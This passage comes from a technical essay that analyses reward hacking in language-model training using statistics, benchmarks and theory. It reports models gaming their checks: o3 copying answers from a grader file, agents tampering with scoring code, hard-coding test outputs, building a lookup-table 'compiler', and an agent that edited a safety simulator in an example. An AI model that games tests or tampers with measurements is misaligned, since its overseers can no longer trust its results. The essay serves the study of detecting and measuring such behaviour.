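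In Deng and colleagues' runs, how often a model hacked before training did not determine when it reached onset. Some models with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach it, while others that hardly hacked at first found the loophole and quickly came to rely on it. However, Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the initial rate was informative.

The training setup partly explains when hacking begins. It began earlier with more attempts per problem, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. It also began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

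The initial rate is also a poor guide to which behaviour will spread. With the example tests, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but it came to dominate. Chance also affects the timing, since repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different steps.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that predicts the range of onsets for a recipe before anyone trains with it. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and then updates them, roughly as

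$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and $\beta$ adds new behaviour, including hacking that spreads from one problem to another. The simulator learns both from a few real runs.

To test it, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted the onset for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. They also ran each new recipe ten times. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median of one group to predict the median of the other. Those predictions were wrong by 23.5%.

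The simulation probably did better than real runs of the same recipe because it generated 100 runs for each recipe, while five real runs give a noisy median. The 23.5% is more useful for comparing runs scored by a judge with runs scored by a stopwatch, because it is the typical difference between two groups of five runs that differ only by chance. If five grounded runs reach onset 20% later than five judged runs, that is very weak evidence of delay.

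Some runs never reached onset, and Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset for these. Both methods had exactly zero error on one of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate. This would happen if most of its runs, real and simulated, ended without an onset. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to about 13% and 27%.

The simulator was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset (a loss of 0.079 against 0.083; lower is better). A developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over would care more about that early step than about the median. The simulator also learned from runs with the same problems and the same loophole, so it cannot predict a hack that none of those runs contained.

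It did help with choosing the order of problems. Deng and colleagues used it to select four promising orders, and in real training onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders. The reward was the same throughout. An experimenter who changed both the order and the reward could therefore attribute a large delay to the reward when the order caused it.

### Treating onset as survival data

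If a run stops at step 400 without reaching onset, we know only that any onset would come later. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. Recording its onset as step 400 makes the average onset too early, and leaving out censored runs is worse, because only the runs that hacked early remain. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still well, and their methods also work for training runs.

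A *survival curve* gives the estimated share of runs that have not yet reached onset at each step. Suppose an experimenter starts ten grounded runs of 400 steps. Four reach onset, at steps 80, 150, 200 and 300. One crashes at step 120 without having reached it, and five finish clean. At step 80, nine of the ten runs remain clean. The crashed run then leaves the pool, so at step 150 seven of eight remain clean, then six of seven, then five of six. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies these shares:

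$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.56$$

An estimated 56% of runs would therefore get through 400 steps without an onset. The crashed run counts only until it crashed.

Ordinary survival models assume that every run would reach onset eventually, which is what delay predicts. A *mixture cure model* adds a group that never will. Researchers developed such models for treatments that cure some patients and not others. The formula is

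$$S(t) = (1-p) + p\,S_u(t)$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of all runs still clean at step $t$, $1-p$ is the *cured fraction*, and $S_u(t)$ is the share still clean among the other runs, which are *susceptible*. In this model, removal means that the cured fraction is above zero, so some runs never hack however long they last. If removal is complete, the fraction is 1. Delay means that the cured fraction is zero and the runs reach onset later than they would under the judge. Grounding could also cure some runs and delay the rest.

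An experimenter could instead define the event as a fall in true value of more than the margin, rather than the onset of hacking, and record the step at which it happens. The cured fraction then estimates the share of runs in which that fall never happens, which is closer to the definition of removal used so far.

Removal and delay can produce nearly the same survival curve for a long time. In the table below, the middle column shows what happens if half of the runs are cured and half of the remaining susceptible runs reach onset every 100 steps. The right-hand column shows what happens if no run is cured and the risk per step is constant, set so that the two columns agree at step 400.

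| Training steps | Clean runs if half are cured | Clean runs if none are cured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 85% |
| 200 | 63% | 73% |
| 400 | 53% | 53% |
| 800 | 50% | 28% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 8% |

With 20 runs, the comparison at step 100 is about 15 clean runs against 17, a difference that could easily be chance. At step 1,600, it is 10 against 1 or 2.

### Whether the runs were long enough

In 1992, the statisticians Maller and Zhou asked how to tell whether a study has followed its patients long enough to identify a cured group. Follow-up is *sufficient* if it continues past the time by which every susceptible patient would have had the event. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that without sufficient follow-up, a patient censored late could be either cured or just slow to have the event, and the data cannot determine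 the cured fraction.

They demonstrate one of Maller and Zhou's tests on a leukaemia trial with 261 patients. The last event (a relapse, death or other treatment failure) came at 4.60 years and the longest follow-up was 7.28 years, so the trial ended with 2.68 years without events. The survival curve levelled off at 33%. The test counts the events in the 2.68 years before the last one. If events were frequent in that period and then stopped for an equally long one, there are probably no susceptible patients left. There were 19 events, and the test requires at least 10, so the follow-up was long enough to pass. When Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling.

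Few AI experiments could meet this standard. A grounded arm with 20 runs and eight onsets cannot meet it, however long the runs are, because it has fewer than ten events in total.

Even passing a test for sufficient follow-up may be misleading. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) reports simulations in which Maller and Zhou's 1996 test indicated sufficient follow-up too often, especially when follow-up was long. Here, this error would make delay look like removal. Judging the plateau by eye is also unsafe. Yuen and Musta warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) that it can lead researchers to overestimate the cured fraction.

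Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe another method, which is more useful for planning. The analyst fits models with and without a cured group. If the model with a cured group fits better and its cured fraction is above 2.5%, the analyst divides the share of susceptible patients who are still event-free at the end by the share of all patients who are still event-free then. Follow-up counts as sufficient if this ratio is below 0.05. In the leukaemia trial it was 0.006. In the invented example with half the runs cured, it is 0.12 at step 400 and falls below 0.05 at about step 530. An experimenter could use pilot runs to estimate when the ratio will fall below 0.05 and so decide how long the main runs should be.

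Changes in monitoring can also affect the answer. In a transplant study with 48 patients, active follow-up ended after one year. Evidence for a cured group was weak in the full data, but strong when Mudunkotuwa and colleagues used only the first year of data. An experimenter who audits every saved version of an agent up to step 200, and only a few after that, could have a similar problem.

In training runs, the survival curve can also flatten because the learning rate has fallen, whatever the reward is. Deng and colleagues, for example, lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If such a schedule ends at zero, the learning rate is below 2.5% of its peak for the last tenth of the run, so the agent hardly changes and few runs can reach onset in that period. Keeping the learning rate constant removes this artefact, and plotting survival against KL divergence makes it visible.

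### When no run hacks

If every run in the grounded arm is clean, the experimenter can use the same upper bound as for clean audits, counting each run once no matter how many of its episodes are audited. If 20 runs finish without an onset, the chance that a run reaches onset within the tested length could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Lowering this bound to 5% takes 59 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials.

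The bound applies only to the conditions tested. In Roth and colleagues' experiment with sequences of word games, two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never hacked. But across a wider set of games with hidden answers, Qwen3.6-Plus read the answers in 12% of sequences and Kimi K2.5 in 1.8%.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind, which depends on the alternatives being compared. Suppose half of the judged runs reach onset. If grounding made no difference, the chance of 20 clean grounded runs would be about one in a million, so grounding clearly had an effect. The same result is much weaker evidence about whether the chance of onset per run is now 10% or 5%. It is $(0.90/0.95)^{20} \approx 0.34$ times as likely at 10% as at 5%, so it favours 5% by a factor of only about three.

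Clean runs are even less informative about delay. If the risk of onset is the same at every step, 20 clean runs of 400 steps rule out a median onset earlier than about step 1,850. A grounded reward that moved the median from step 200 to step 2,000 could easily produce this result. Assuming a constant risk is also optimistic, because a hack takes time to spread. If hacking cannot reach half of the outputs before step 500, even a thousand runs of 400 steps will all be clean.

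### Counting kinds of hack

An experimenter can plot the number of kinds of hack an agent has been found to use against the number of outputs audited. This *discovery curve* usually rises quickly and then flattens as new examples repeat old kinds. Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is difficult.

Ecologists have long faced this problem when surveying rainforest insects. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults in software. The paper treats each input as an individual animal and the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species.

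His main tool is the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new species:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why this works, take one of the $n$ samples away at random. Its species is missing from the rest only if it was seen just once, which has probability $f_1/n$. The next sample is in almost the same position relative to the ones already collected.

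Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, the chance was 0.8 in a million. The time since the last discovery was a much worse guide, because it could change by several orders of magnitude within seconds.

A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of species, including the unseen ones:

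$$\hat{S} = S(n) + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $S(n)$ is the number found so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and the formula gave a total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was therefore about 18% higher than the later one.

Suppose the kernel company's auditors confirm 500 hacks from one saved version of the agent and sort them into 12 kinds, of which five appear once and two appear twice. The chance that the next hack is of a new kind is 5/500, or 1%. The Chao1 estimate is about 18 kinds in total, so perhaps six have not been found yet. If the 500 hacks came from a random sample of 10,000 kernels, the chance that the next kernel contains a new kind of hack is 5/10,000, or 0.05%.

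The same estimate can help when auditors have found no hacks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that Good–Turing gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an undiscovered error must belong to an undiscovered species. The company could group 10,000 kernels automatically by the system functions they call and inspect one from each group. If all the inspected kernels are honest and 40 groups have a single member, the chance that the next kernel is a hack is at most about 0.4%. This works only if hacks and honest kernels never fall into the same group.

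The counts depend on how finely the auditors divide hacks into kinds. Treating every way of replacing the timing function as a separate kind will give more kinds and more singletons than treating them all as one. The auditors should therefore agree on the categories before they see which arm an output came from. They should also audit the same number of outputs from each arm, because they will find fewer kinds if they audit fewer outputs.

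A more serious problem is that these formulas assume the source of the samples stays the same. Fuzzers adapt to what they have found, and although Böhme's estimates mostly held up, he reports a clear failure. Ten minutes into the image-library test, he forecast that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%. A training agent changes far more than a fuzzer does, so it is safer to make a separate estimate for each saved version than to pool samples from the whole run.

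Training can also hide hacks that the agent would use if its usual one stopped working. Once an agent attacks the timer in 99% of its kernels, nearly every new hack is a repeat, and the Good–Turing estimate approaches zero. If the company then repairs the timer, the agent may start exploiting other faults.

### Patching after every exploit

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when developers block each exploit and keep training. Their sandbox, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations. For those 32, they removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, then tested whether a model would find the loopholes again.

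In one environment, the model earns points for getting a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. It writes a plan, and a second language model translates the plan into actions, simulates the result and scores it with a fixed rubric. After each round of training, the system writes a rule against each successful exploit. Any later plan that breaks one of these rules earns no points.

No plan reached a real airline or regulator, so the reward counts as a measured outcome only within the simulation. A language model also judged whether a plan exploited a known loophole, although it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 test pairs. Liu, Mou and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

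In the standard runs of ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the historical amendments had closed. Liu, Mou and colleagues then extended five of the environments to 100 rounds:

| Environment | Round with the best score | Distinct loopholes found |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 12 | 64 |
| Basketball salary cap | 36 | 12 |
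| Government procurement | 50 | 46 |

Averaged over the five, scores levelled off early while loopholes kept accumulating. For airline tickets, the best score did not improve after the first round, but the model went on to find dozens more loopholes, which tracking the best score alone would have missed.

The totals probably overstate how many different kinds of exploit the model found. Later plans often kept the same mechanism and changed the wording to comply with the newest rule. The reward also pushed the model to keep searching, because it favoured plans that beat the previous best score and gave nothing for repeating a forbidden one. Ordinary training does not discourage repetition in this way. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments, so the model may have been running out of new exploits there.

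Liu, Mou and colleagues also varied the penalties for bad outcomes, such as losing an account or having content removed, from zero to 20 times their normal size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of historical loopholes that the model eventually found. In three environments where the model normally found 70% of them, adding a KL penalty at any of five strengths left the figure between 67% and 73%. Making the model's sampling much less random reduced the figure the most, to 57%. A developer who measured only the time to the first hack would have concluded that heavier penalties worked, even though the model eventually found nearly as many loopholes.

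## Testing how the pattern changes with ability, data and task length

The experiments so far follow one agent at one level of ability. A kernel company that finds no over-optimisation in a model with 7 billion parameters will soon replace that model with a more capable one and assign longer tasks, so the company needs to know whether the result will still hold. The experimenter can test this by repeating the comparison between judge and stopwatch at several levels of ability and task difficulty.

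Under removal, the largest fall in true value stays within the margin at every level. (Benchmarks with visible and hidden tests usually report the gap between the two scores instead, and removal then predicts that this gap stays within a margin.) Under delay, a grounded arm that looked safe with a weak agent or easy tasks starts to show a fall when the agent is abler or the tasks are harder. Under relocation, attacks on the tests, clock and logs make up a growing share of all hacks. With invented numbers and a margin of 3 points, the trends might look like this:

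| Measure in the grounded arm | Weak agent | Middling agent | Able agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in true value, under removal | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point |
| Largest fall in true value, under delay | 1 point | 2 points | 9 points |
| Boundary's share of all hacks, under relocation | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The boundary's share of hacks can mislead by itself. Suppose a weak agent tries to impress a judge in 8% of its outputs and attacks the measurement boundary in 2%, so the boundary's share is 20%. If a more capable agent tries to impress the judge in only 1% of its outputs but still attacks the boundary in 2%, the share rises to 67% even though boundary hacks are no more frequent. The experimenter should therefore report the rate of boundary hacks as well.

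### How much delay more data can buy

The judge arm has a dimension that the stopwatch lacks, which is the amount of human preference data behind the reward. Aouad and colleagues derived a law for how far this data can take an agent. They assume that the true values of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $p$ of these answers are relevant to any given prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data reveal nothing about the others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best an agent can do is to pick the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws. Combined with the limit from the divergence budget $K$, this gives

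$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Gains therefore grow roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, further divergence cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data increases the useful divergence by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, whether the company starts with a thousand comparisons or a million. In best-of-n selection, drawing 10*n* samples instead of *n* adds roughly the same amount of divergence.

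This is a pattern of delay. In the running example, true value peaks at 12 nats in the judge arm and 28 nats in the grounded arm. If the turning point moved with the useful budget, a company that kept its judge would need $e^{16}$, or about nine million, times as many comparisons to get the same delay. It could need even more. Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a small set of answers to show that an agent can nearly achieve the limit, and with that design ten times the data adds only about 1.15 nats.

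Their experiments support part of this. They trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each judge, recorded the highest true value that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest judge, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. These fits cover the peak's height but not its position, so the figure of 2.3 nats is deduced from the theory and still needs a direct test.

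The timing of the data may matter more than the amount. Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if developers retrained the judge on fresh comparisons several times during training. Assume that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and that distances in $d$, the square root of the divergence, add up. After $k$ rounds, true value would be

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

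Setting the slope to zero shows that $k$ rounds make the turning point in $d$ $k$ times as far away, so the divergence there grows by a factor of $k^2$. With four rounds, it would rise from 12 nats to 192. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. The equivalent for a grounded reward would be repairing the tests between rounds. In the SocioHack experiments, every discovered exploit led to a new rule, but the model kept finding more exploits.

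There is little reason to expect the law for preference data to hold for measured outcomes. The law arises because a judge lacks information about answers that nobody compared, whereas a stopwatch can time a new kernel directly. Timings go wrong because the stopwatch is faulty or the test inputs are unrepresentative. More runs with the same faulty stopwatch will repeat the fault, so more data may not delay the turning point at all. But a single repair to the stopwatch could remove a hack completely, which the logarithmic law doesn't allow for.

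The closest thing to $M$ in the grounded arm is the number of different programs in the test suite. An experimenter could train agents against suites of 10, 100 and 1,000 programs and plot the turning points. If the turning point moves by an equal step from each suite size to the next, that would suggest something like the law for preferences. If it stays where it is, the agent is probably exploiting a fault that all the suites share.

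### Larger judges and larger agents

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the judge, while keeping the agent at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficient $\beta$, which makes the curve bend downwards, fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed. A larger judge therefore delayed the turning point.

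When they varied the data instead, more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ showed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

Agent size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues (2022) compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to over-optimise sooner. The larger agent started from a higher true value and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and true value. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, so the results are useful mainly as a baseline for later tests.

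More recent evidence shows that larger judges are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight public reward models, with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored good answers above hacked ones. They did so in 68% to 84% of cases on average. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several with 3 or 8 billion on most types of hack. Gao and colleagues' judges shared one design and one source of data, whereas these models came from different families, so how a judge is trained may easily matter more than its size.

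Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weak verifier on agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The verifier's errors spread much as they had with the 7-billion-parameter agent, though the larger agents scored higher with the independent panel. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter agent, step 200 for the 14-billion and step 400 for the 32-billion. With only one run per size, these peaks show no clear trend. At every size, the score ended training less than 2% below its peak, which would count as a plateau under a 3-point margin even though the verifier's errors were spreading.

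Outcome-only rewards score the result and ignore how the model reached it, much like a stopwatch. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these rewards still had an average effect in the wrong direction with a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas rewards that took account of the answer produced an average improvement at every size. Hacking became rarer as models grew, but the lowest rate in any combination of size, reward and data was 11.9%, which is evidence that scale alone does not remove it.

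### Abrupt shifts

These trends are gradual, but hacking can also appear suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They gave the agents nine flawed rewards, most computed from measured outcomes such as average speed. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

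One of the agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small versions of the agent learned to merge smoothly, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger versions learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Average speed went up because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average journey time also went up because the stopped car never arrived. The speed measurements were accurate, so in the terms used earlier, the recording gap was zero and the whole problem was a value gap.

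Forms of ability other than network size also mattered. In the traffic simulation, finer control of the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulation, more accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect. An ability test that varies only the number of parameters could therefore miss a decline in true reward caused by better tools or sensors.

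Some of these falls depend on how one defines true value. The insulin agents earned reward for lowering a patient's health risk, and larger agents did lower it, but they also used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. A patient who cared only about health would see no fall. In the Atari game, larger agents scored more points when rewarded for surviving without shooting, so greater ability does not always make a flawed reward more harmful.

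Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. None of their detectors was reliable. On at least one of five tasks, each detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose the kernel company tests models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and finds hacking only in the largest. It cannot tell whether hacking rose gradually from 8 billion or appeared suddenly at 60 billion. Testing more sizes between 8 and 70 billion would show which happened. Even if the company found no hacking at any of the three sizes, that would not guarantee that the next size up is free of it.

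### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The simulated agents of 2022 were tiny. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks closer to a coding agent's normal work. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps. The models worked in a sandbox with a command line and Python but no internet access.

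A program outside the sandbox recomputes the answers to decide whether the agent succeeded. Separate rules search the record of commands and files for six kinds of hack, such as reading leaked answers, tampering with the scoring code and faking intermediate results. A run can therefore succeed and still contain a hack. Thaman left scoring files within the agent's reach, as many public benchmarks do, but did not plant loopholes.

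In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the files in the task folder, find one where the grader kept the answers, and copy them out.

The table shows seven of the 13 models. The harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat.

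| Model | Tasks solved | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability, measured by tasks solved, does not predict hacking here. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved the most tasks, but one never hacked the standard versions and the other did so in more than a tenth of cases. Training method seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3's hack rate was 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), while R1-Zero's was 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%)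 and was higher than V3's in all four families. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

Each model attempted only ten instances per family and 35 chains of linked tasks. Ten instances of six steps make 60 observations, so the lowest possible nonzero rate in one family should be about 1.7%, yet the paper gives family rates as low as 0.3%. Differences between models with low rates therefore mean very little. Thaman also checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed hacks, but finding none in 50 runs is compatible with hacks in up to 6% of such runs, which is more than the recorded rate for most of the models.

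The benchmark also has no comparison arm that uses a judge, and Thaman did not train any of the models on its tasks. The results therefore show how often existing models attack a measurement boundary, but not whether grounding caused the attacks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

### Harder and longer tasks

All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest work gets longer. A successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, while the shortcuts stayed the same. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern with five newer models in their text-based games, where hacking rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game.

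This is what delay predicts. An experimenter who tested Claude Opus 4.5 only on the standard tasks would have found no hacks and might have inferred that none would appear. However, the result for any single model with a low hack rate is weak evidence. Opus 4.5's true rate on the standard tasks could be up to 1.3%, which is higher than the 1.2% observed on the harder ones. The evidence for delay is that the hack rate changed in the same direction in all 13 models.

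Length needs a more careful baseline, because a longer chain has more chances to contain a hack. If an agent hacks each step independently with probability *h*, the chance of at least one hack in a chain of *L* steps is

$$1 - (1-h)^L$$

If an agent has the same 1% chance of hacking at each step, the chance that it hacks at least once is 2% over two steps, 4.9% over five and 6.8% over seven. So a hacking rate that rises with task length is not evidence that long tasks make an agent more inclined to hack. The experimenter should compare the rate per step.

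In Thaman's chains, hacking was rare at lengths one and two, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. A constant risk per step would not produce a jump followed by a plateau. Thaman points out that step five is the first with a hidden check. Agents can test their own work in the first four steps, but at step five they have to submit work they cannot verify. If this is the cause, the jump has little to do with length. Moving the hidden check to step two in some chains would test this. The jump may also be partly due to chance, because each model ran only five chains at each length, and the average rate of 8.1% at length five represents only about five chains with hacking.

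*SpecBench* covers a much wider range of lengths. Its 30 main tasks range from a small file parser, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

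Size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and some of the gap must come from ordinary mistakes. A larger program has more parts that can fail to work together, and the hidden tests check whether they do work together. Agents also used deliberate hacks, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs. The trend with length is strong evidence that visible tests become a worse guide to true value on long tasks, but weaker evidence that agents cheat more.

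Models with better scores on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps, though no gap reached zero. This is compatible with the high hack rates of some capable models in Thaman's experiment, because the two studies measure different things. A more capable agent writes programs that fail fewer hidden tests, but it may also copy the answers when it finds them. Its true value can therefore rise while its boundary hacks become more common, which is the mixture of removal and relocation described earlier.

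### A theorem about very capable agents

Experiments cannot test agents that do not exist yet, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about what happens when ability has no limit. In their setup, a designer writes down a fixed reward that depends only on the outcome. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected reward.

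Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to maximise a random reward, which is far worse. They count a result as catastrophic if its average true value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these baselines.

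In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $s$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $a$ the share that the agent is able to bring about, and $v$ the required probability of a safe result. To achieve $v$, the reward must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right]$$

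The expression in brackets is roughly how much it takes to identify a safe outcome. The factor $1/a$ is there because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so has to identify enough safe ones to cover every case.

How demanding this is depends on the numbers. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable and the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, the reward needs about 2.3 million bits. That is 0.3 megabytes, less than many test suites. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far more extreme. They count the whole future record of a software system as one outcome, so they suggest that specifying an outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem establishes the formula, but its alarming conclusion depends on estimates of quantities that nobody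 has measured.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is false for kernels, since two kernels whose run times differ by a microsecond are worth almost the same. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, and replaces $a$ with the chance that the agent can reach a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if similar outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable together. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of them. The factor then falls from a million to about 1.6. So whether the theorem is a serious obstacle depends on how attainable outcomes are distributed, which is an open question for real tasks.

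If the theorem's assumptions hold, no fixed reward removes Goodhart effects once the agent is able enough, unless the designer can supply an enormous amount of information. An experiment could still find removal over the range it tests, because the theorem doesn't give the level of ability at which failure begins. Another result in the paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is consistent with delay. Under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can beat the untrained baseline if the optimisation pressure is low enough. Together, the two results suggest that performance rises and then falls, though the point at which it starts to fall is unknown.

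The paper's main example illustrates relocation, although the theorem does not predict it. A coding agent manages an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces recorded outages, and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The theorem also does not favour rewards based on measured outcomes over those based on human judgement, because it covers rewards learned from human opinions of outcomes too.

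Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could keep learning what people want and update the reward during training, much as Silver and Sutton propose, but they leave the analysis to future work. An experimenter could test this by adding a third arm at each level of ability, in which the company repairs its tests at fixed intervals. If repairs keep pace with hacking, true value should hold up in this arm at levels of ability where it falls under the unchanged tests. If Byrnes is right, this advantage should disappear once agents can plan around the repairs.

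## Testing whether hacking has moved to the measurement

To test for relocation, the experimenter has to track true value and count hacks in both the judge arm and the grounded arm. Counting hacks separately at each link between the world and the score also shows which part of the measurement needs repair.

### Counting hacks link by link

The experimenter begins by listing the links and putting an independent check on each one. For the kernel agent, the list might look like this:

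| Link | What can go wrong | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| From users' data to test inputs | The kernel is fast only on the tests | Time it on a private collection of users' programs |
| From test run to clock reading | The clock misses some of the work | Re-time the kernel and the reference on a separate machine |
| From clock reading to log | The agent alters the entry | Send a copy of each reading to storage the agent cannot write to |
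| From log to score | The agent alters the scoring code | Recompute the score with a clean copy of the code |

The judge arm also needs a check on the judge. One option is to remove comments and other text that does not affect how the code runs, then see whether the judge gives the kernel a lower grade.

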